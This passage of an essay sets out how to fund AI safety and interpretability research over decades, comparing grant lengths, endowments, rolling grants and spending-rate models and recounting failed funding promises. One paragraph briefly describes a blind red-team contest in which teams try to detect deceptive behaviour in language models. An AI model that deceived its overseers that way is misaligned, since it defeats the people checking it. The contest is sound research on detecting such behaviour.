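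By 2026 dictionaries had lost that position. Schmidt Sciences' call for proposals excluded research on improving them unless it also tested whether they help to monitor or steer a model. Posts on Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* show how often the site has had to add something new. It added circuit tracing in June 2025 and, in May 2026, autoencoders that turn activations into ordinary sentences. In June 2026 it added a catalogue of more than 36,000 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words.

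Then some researchers went back to neurons. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable after all. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open model have a single main job, if one treats their positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If these findings are right, researchers need feature dictionaries much less than they thought, and a ten-year grant made in 2024 to build them would have eight years left. The return to neurons could also be over in two years.

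Some rough arithmetic shows how much this matters for the length of a grant. Suppose a particular method has a 30 per cent chance each year of falling out of use, while the need to read and change a model's activations has a 5 per cent chance of disappearing. Both figures are invented. The share of a grant that pays for something people still want is then:

| What the grant pays for | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
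|---|---|---|---|
| A particular method | 85% | 55% | 32% |
| Access to models' internals | 98% | 90% | 80% |

A funder could reasonably commit to paying for access to models for ten years and for any particular method for two. The Eiffel Tower experiment needs the same access whether researchers are looking for neurons, features or something nobody has thought of yet. Researchers will also keep needing computers big enough to hold the models and engineers who know the software.

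TransformerLens has offered much the same service throughout, but its maintainers had to replace the original design completely. A grant that specified the old design would have prevented the improvement users most wanted. Neuronpedia survived three changes of direction because Lin was free to make them, and Chen, whose $2,500 went to the game, later called it "one of my most prescient grants". A ten-year grant to Lin would have looked good in 2026, but one restricted to the game would have looked absurd within a year. General support lets grantees change direction, as it did for MIRI's leaders. The risk of ending up with something else entirely is smaller with Neuronpedia, because the funder can see every month whether researchers are using the site.

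Schmidt Sciences is running a contest with NDIF and Bau that could help funders choose between methods. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes red teams competing against blue teams, who have to detect deceptive behaviour in language models without knowing beforehand what it is. This blind test could compare neurons, dictionaries and much simpler techniques on the same cases, and organisers could repeat it as methods change. However, outsiders cannot apply to take part, and Manifund notes that the programme's page no longer mentions a future funding round.

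The cost of keeping up may also fall. Larson is building a tool in which Claude drafts the adapter for a new model, and hopes to automate the job eventually. Lin found in 2025 that a single prompt to a coding agent could produce a working application from Neuronpedia's parts. GPUs will still cost money, and someone will still have to notice when an adapter returns numbers that are plausible but wrong. If a funder made a long commitment now, over time less of the money would probably go to writing code, and more to computing and to the few people who can catch such errors.

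## Endowments, institutes and other ways to pay for decades of work

A funder who promises to pay for access to neural networks' internals until 2036 also has to ensure that the promise is kept. The programme officer who signed it may leave, the donor may lose the money, or the university that employs the researchers may close the group. Funders have tried several ways of making such promises binding on themselves.

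An endowment is the most binding option for a donor, who gives the capital away for trustees to invest so that the institute can spend the return. Trustees also hold a spend-down fund, but they spend all of it by a set date. With core funding, the funder keeps the capital, pays for an institute's staff and buildings, and reviews the whole institute about every five years. A centre grant supports a university group for about ten years, usually with a review partway through.

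A focused research organisation (FRO), a newer idea, is an independent team of perhaps ten to thirty people with five to seven years of money to build a tool or dataset that no company would sell and no professor would get much credit for. Then it closes, or finds a home for what it built. The Lean FRO started in 2023 with about five years of money from the Simons and Sloan foundations and other donors. It maintains Lean, the software with which mathematicians, and now AI companies, check proofs by computer. This arrangement would suit TransformerLens well but a theory group badly, because a theory group can't say in advance what it will have built.

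With a rolling grant, the funder decides every year whether to add another year to the end. If the funder declines, a group on a three-year rolling grant still has two years of money. NASA funded universities in a similar way in the 1960s and called it step funding.

| Arrangement | Length of the promise | Who can end it | Money to set aside for each $1m a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | no end | its trustees, or a host that holds the money | $25m |
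| Ten-year spend-down fund | ten years | its trustees | $8.1m |
| Centre grant | ten years with a review | the funder at the review, or the university | $5–10m |
| Focused research organisation | five to seven years | its board, or a funder that pays in stages | $5–7m |
| Core-funded institute | five years, usually renewed | the funder at a review | $5m |
| Three-year rolling grant | always two to three years | the funder, with two years' notice | $3m |

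The first two sums assume that investments earn 4 per cent a year after inflation, and the others ignore returns.

To promise a group $1 million a year for ever, a funder needs eight times as much money as it would for a three-year rolling grant, which already gives the group plenty of notice before its funding ends. The rolling grant also gives the funder time to correct a mistake. If a funder turns down sound programmes 7 per cent of the time at each yearly decision, only about half of those on one-year grants get through nine decisions. On a rolling grant, the funder can restore the missing year the following January, so a programme is in real danger only after two refusals in a row, and 96 per cent get through nine decisions without two in a row. But this assumes that refusals are random mistakes, and a funder who has lost faith in theoretical research will refuse both times.

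### What $160 million buys

The $160 million that Coefficient Giving set aside for Resolution is enough to endow an institute. If investments earned 4 per cent a year after inflation, and each researcher cost $400,000 a year including computing and overheads, the money could go like this:

| How trustees spend it | Per year | Researchers | Researcher-years before transformative AI, at a 5.5% chance of arrival each year | The same, at 16% |
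|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the return, for ever | $6.4m | 16 | 290 | 100 |
| All of it over ten years | $19.7m | 49 | 380 | 250 |
| All of it over three years, ignoring returns | $53m | 133 | 370 | 320 |

The two yearly chances roughly match Ord's forecast and Kokotajlo's from earlier in 2026. The permanent endowment does worst under both, and would need 31 years to pay for as much work as the ten-year fund pays for in ten.

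The table understates the endowment's value in one way, because the trustees would still have $160 million when transformative AI arrives, while the other funds may have nothing. If the trustees may spend the capital in an emergency, they could pay for a great deal of automated research in the last year. The table overstates the three-year option, since nobody could hire 133 good alignment researchers in a month, and all of them would be looking for work in 2029. Resolution's plan for 40 to 80 people is about what the ten-year fund could support.

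An endowment also supports fewer researchers if their pay rises faster than prices, and AI companies have been pushing pay up. If pay rose 5 per cent a year faster than inflation, the money that supports 16 researchers now would support ten in 2036 and six in 2046. The law also requires American private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, a figure that Congress chose without systematic research. A foundation that earned 4 per cent a year after inflation would lose about 1 per cent of its real value each year. The rule does not apply to universities and public charities.

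### Patient donors

The economist Philip Trammell, the best-known advocate of waiting to give, argued in a 2020 interview that most donors give too soon (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...*). A thousand dollars that earns 5 per cent a year grows to about $130,000 in a century. By then people will know more about how to help, and at some point in the century money will probably matter more.

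Trammell also gave a rule for how much to spend in the meantime. If every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, then at a typical time in history donors should spend each year a share of their capital equal to the yearly risk that the money becomes useless, because of extinction, confiscation or trustees who drift from the original purpose. The rate of return doesn't affect this share. A higher return makes saving more productive, but it also makes the future richer, so each dollar saved does less good there, and the two effects cancel.

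For AI safety, that risk has to include the arrival of transformative AI. Adding two percentage points for all other risks to the chances in the table gives 7.5 and 18 per cent a year. Spending 4 per cent of a fund each year is too slow at either figure. That rate would suit someone who expects the money to have an even chance of still being useful after about 17 years.

The answer changes if extra money runs out of good uses more quickly. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a general formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928 and that it credits to Trammell in this form. With a little rearranging, the share of capital to spend each year is

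*r* + (*δ* − *r*)/*η*

where *r* is the return on investments, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *η* measures how fast extra spending loses its value. When *η* is 1, every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, and the formula reduces to Trammell's rule. When *η* is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the last one, and when it is 5, a sixteenth as much. With a 4 per cent return, the best shares are:

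| Yearly risk | *η* = 1 | *η* = 2 | *η* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 7.5% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| 18% | 18% | 11% | 6.8% |

The higher *η* is, the closer the best plan comes to spending only the return, as an endowment does. This matters for agent foundations, a field so small that Iliad's conference drew about 35 people. Once everyone who can do such work has a salary, more money this year adds little, while a year without salaries could end the field. Something close to an endowment might therefore suit a very small field even on fairly short timelines. It would suit interpretability much less, because teams there can always use more computing power.

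When a foundation should spend its money also depends on other donors' plans. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models funders who care about the same cause but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest versions, the impatient funders pay for everything at first and the patient ones pay for everything later. The gain from waiting is largest for a patient funder with a small share of the money. On this reasoning, if Coefficient Giving spends heavily before 2030, a small foundation that cares about the 2030s should save now and use the money then to support theorists whom nobody else is funding.

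But the small foundation should also consider whether much richer donors will arrive. Trammell discussed a case with a two-thirds chance that new donors make the saved money worthless, which cuts its expected value to a third. He thought this minor compared with the growth of money over centuries. A safety funder can't wait that long, and at 4 per cent, money takes 28 years to triple, which is the growth needed to offset that loss.

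Trammell guessed in 2020 that donors aligned with effective altruism were spending about 5 per cent of their assets a year, which he thought was a little high. He saw about a one in three chance that within five years he would decide he should have recommended saving less. He also said that people who expected transformative AI within five years should act on that.

### A model made for AI safety

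*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using a model of AI safety spending. In the model, a single funder starts with all the money meant for AI safety, $4 billion. Each year it spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Both kinds of spending have steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast, and doubling the influence budget makes influence grow only 1.15 times as fast. Research loses 3 per cent of its value a year as methods become outdated, while influence loses half its value in under three years.

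When AGI arrives, the stocks of research and influence determine the chance that it goes well. The chance follows an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts achieve little, the middle ones a lot, and the last ones little again. The funder picks the spending plan with the highest overall chance of success. These are the average shares of capital that it should have spent each year up to 2030:

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
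|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the field was then spending at most 3 per cent of its capital a year. In their model, the best spending plan gives a higher chance of success than spending a constant 4 per cent a year. The chance is 39 per cent higher if the problem is of medium difficulty and AGI arrives around 2030, but less than 2 per cent higher if the problem is hard and AGI arrives around 2050.

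The ten-year version of the $160 million fund spends 12 per cent of its capital in the first year, which matches the middle of the table. The three-year version spends 33 per cent, close to the figure for a hard problem and an early arrival. The permanent endowment spends 4 per cent, which is below every entry. However, Cook and Corlouer assumed that the field's capital was growing by 20 per cent a year, partly through new donors, and that this growth would slow to 8.5 per cent. A fixed gift that earns 4 per cent shrinks at spending rates that the whole field could have sustained. When they assumed slower growth, the best spending rate in their model was lower, though still higher than the field's actual rate at the time.

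In the model, faster spending is better if research is highly serial, so that each advance makes the next one more expensive. The researchers did not expect this and left the explanation for later. Keeping money for the end also helps. If the funder gets clear warning and can spend 10 per cent of its money in the last six months, the chance of success rises by 36 per cent. With a year's warning and 20 per cent of the money, it rises by 56 per cent. These gains support writing an emergency clause into any endowment for AI safety, and they fit Nesov's argument that AI systems could finish an agenda quickly near the end.

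These numbers are too rough to rely on heavily. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook, who estimated them, said he spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The model leaves out research funded by others, which the researchers considered its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. It also gives no value to money left over after AGI arrives. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that leftover money has value, which makes saving more attractive.

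*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the same model to estimate how much a funder gains by changing plan after learning that its forecast was wrong. A funder who is nearly certain of medium timelines and then learns that they are short gains 40 per cent. A funder who is nearly certain of short timelines and then learns that they are medium gains 20 per cent. Spending too slowly is therefore the worse mistake in this model, and a funder cannot correct it if the money is in an endowment that nobody may break.

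### Four institutions that pay for the long run

| Institution | Source of money | Sum | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton | its own endowment | $5m in 1930, over $1bn now | none for permanent professors |
| Howard Hughes Medical Institute | its own endowment | over $20bn | each scientist every seven years |
| MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, Cambridge | the UK's Medical Research Council | tens of millions of pounds a year | every five years |
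| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | the Leverhulme Trust | £10m over ten years | partway through |

Louis Bamberger and Caroline Bamberger Fuld sold their department store in 1929 and used $5 million of the proceeds to found the Institute for Advanced Study. It has around 200 visitors a year and fewer than 30 permanent professors, who don't have to teach classes or renew grants. Albert Einstein, John von Neumann and Kurt Gödel all worked there.

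The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton is the standard example of how comfort can make researchers less productive. The mathematician Richard Hamming thought it had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created. Richard Feynman, who turned down a job there, believed that people without students or experiments had nothing to fall back on when their ideas ran out. But the Institute appoints people at their peak, and most of them would have done less afterwards anywhere. For a fairer comparison, the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, with contenders who narrowly missed it. The winners published noticeably less afterwards, and nearly half of the drop came from trying unfamiliar subjects. Some of the apparent complacency may therefore be the exploration that secure funding is supposed to encourage.

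An endowment doesn't protect every project inside the institute that owns it. Von Neumann built one of the first modern computers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and laboratories around the world copied its design. Some of the professors disliked having engineers there, and the Institute ended the project in 1958, a year after von Neumann died. MIRI's theorists lost their place in much the same way, even though MIRI had money in the bank.

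Howard Hughes founded the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in 1953 and gave it his aircraft company. For three decades it spent little on research relative to what it owned, and critics called it a tax shelter. In 1984, eight years after Hughes died, a court appointed new trustees, who sold the company to General Motors for about $5 billion and made the institute one of the largest private funders of biology. Its endowment had kept it alive for thirty years in which it did little for science, so a donor has to care at least as much about who the trustees are as about the size of the gift.

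The Medical Research Council (MRC), rather than an endowment, pays the running costs of the Laboratory of Molecular Biology. It reviews the lab's groups every five years, mainly on what they have done since the last review. Max Perutz began working on the structure of haemoglobin in 1937, got steady MRC support ten years later, and solved the structure in 1959. In 1963 Sydney Brenner proposed using a tiny worm to study the genetics of nervous systems. His first major paper on it came out in 1974, and the group published the worm's complete wiring diagram in 1986. Researchers all over the world now use the worm.

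Five-year reviews didn't stop either programme, probably because the reviewers knew the field and the laboratory's leaders defended slow work. Nobody has counted the slow programmes that failed there, and the MRC could close the laboratory at any review. The MRC's newer Centres of Research Excellence can each receive up to £50 million over 14 years.

The Leverhulme Centre, which studies the nature and effects of AI, began its ten-year grant in autumn 2016, before anyone had trained a GPT model. It coped with the change because its remit was broad. For example, researchers who had been adapting animal intelligence tests for AI agents could turn to testing language models. The grant, £1 million a year, was small by 2026 standards, but few people in AI safety have ever been able to plan ten years ahead.

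### Three promises that failed

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By August it had made named AI safety grants totalling $18.7 million, including $6.6 million to Redwood Research. On 10 November the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would not be able to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

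Cook and Corlouer had published their model 18 days earlier. They estimated that the effective altruism community had $32.3 billion available, including $17 billion that belonged to Bankman-Fried. Their equations allowed for faster or slower growth, but not for the loss of half the money in a week.

The people running the bankruptcy also asked grantees to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism organisations, agreed to return about $27 million. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply to it instead, which rescued some of them but left the field relying even more on one funder. If Bankman-Fried had transferred a large sum to independent trustees at the start, they could have moved it out of cryptocurrency, though some of it might still have gone back to FTX's customers.

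In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to work out how to control superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. People who knew the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests and that its share never came near a fifth.

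OpenAI owned the computers, employed the researchers and decided whether it was keeping its promise, and nobody outside the company had a contract to enforce. NVIDIA's promise of computing for British researchers is at least a commitment to another party, but a company can always overstate the value of its own computers. Some promises also lapse. Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that the money seems not to have materialised and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

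The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed because of decisions by its host faculty, not a lack of money. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and its researchers did much of the early work on risks from advanced AI. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13.3 million for it over three years, with a large part conditional on hiring. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, stopped it from hiring and raising funds. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

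A ten-year grant would not have helped, because the institute could not have spent it while it was unable to hire. Its AI governance centre survived. It had left in 2021 to become an independent charity, now known as GovAI, with its own board and the right to employ people. A funder who pays for decades of work inside a university could write a similar exit into the agreement, letting the group take its remaining money elsewhere if the university freezes hiring or closes it. Resolution faces less of this risk because it has no outside host.

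### New institutes and new money

In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He won the Fields Medal in July and went to work on safety at OpenAI within weeks, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize, to join OpenAI*. He is on leave from Toronto and will be the institute's scientific director, according to Hemmadi (2026), *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. The institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from people who build the most advanced models and to work on ways to quantify the risks.

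A one-semester visit could lead to decades of work because most of the visitors have permanent jobs. As an endowment, the institute's first $10 million would pay for one researcher. Spent on visits by 30 professors, it might change what some of them work on for the rest of their careers, while their universities keep paying them. If six of the 30 gave a quarter of their working time to AI safety for the next twenty years, that would come to 30 years of work, worth $12 million at $400,000 a year. It could also come to nothing, because professors with tenure are free to return to their previous research. The institute could find out cheaply by checking what each group of visitors is working on two years later.

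Much larger sums may follow. In *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution expects "an enormous influx of philanthropic capital" from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who will be able to sell Anthropic shares once the company goes public. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and its staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars.

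Patient donors often use donor-advised funds, accounts whose money must eventually go to charity but on no fixed date. The donor gives the money away permanently but can decide later whether to spend it in two years or twenty. Trammell's 2021 paper is relevant to proposals to force these accounts to pay out sooner, which would take away a patient donor's main advantage.

A theory group can't yet plan around money from the OpenAI Foundation. By late September the Foundation had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, Manifund reports. Its target of $1 billion in a year counts approved agreements, and the cash may arrive much later. AI safety is only part of the total. Safety researchers have no way to apply, and the Foundation has publicly named only three people on its AI resilience team, which covers model safety.

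There is a shortage of grantmakers as well as grants. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth. This shortage favours long commitments, because one careful decision about a ten-year grant replaces five decisions about two-year grants. It also favours funding institutes that can choose their own projects, as the MRC did with the Laboratory of Molecular Biology.

### What a permanent fund should hold, and when it should end

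Inside Philanthropy's *A New Fund Wants to Embrace "Patient Philanthropy." Isn't That Already the Norm?* makes the usual complaint that rich people's foundations already keep plenty of wealth out of use. The complaint is fair for a safety fund meant to last for centuries, because on the forecasts that safety funders believe, most of its capital would probably still be unspent when transformative AI arrived. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* defends waiting in other causes, but says that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

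A fixed end date removes much of the problem and some of the drift, because trustees who must finish in ten years have less time to stray from the fund's purpose and no institution to preserve for its own sake. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which has a life of three to seven years, is the closest current example.

Models of when to spend leave out one argument for holding some money back. Much of the field's money comes from people who own parts of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, Anthropic's staff hold Anthropic shares, and both Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. If AI progress stalls, those shares will fall and the donors will have less to give, but transformative AI will also come later, so a ten- or twenty-year research programme will have time to finish. If AI advances very quickly, there will probably be plenty of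 money for quick work.

The remedy is to sell shares early and put the proceeds into something unrelated to AI, as the Bambergers did with their department store. Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion this year. A tenth of that, invested in ordinary bonds and shares outside the technology industry, would support about 30 researchers for ten years, until 2036. Trustees could have the right to spend it all at once if transformative AI looked a year away.
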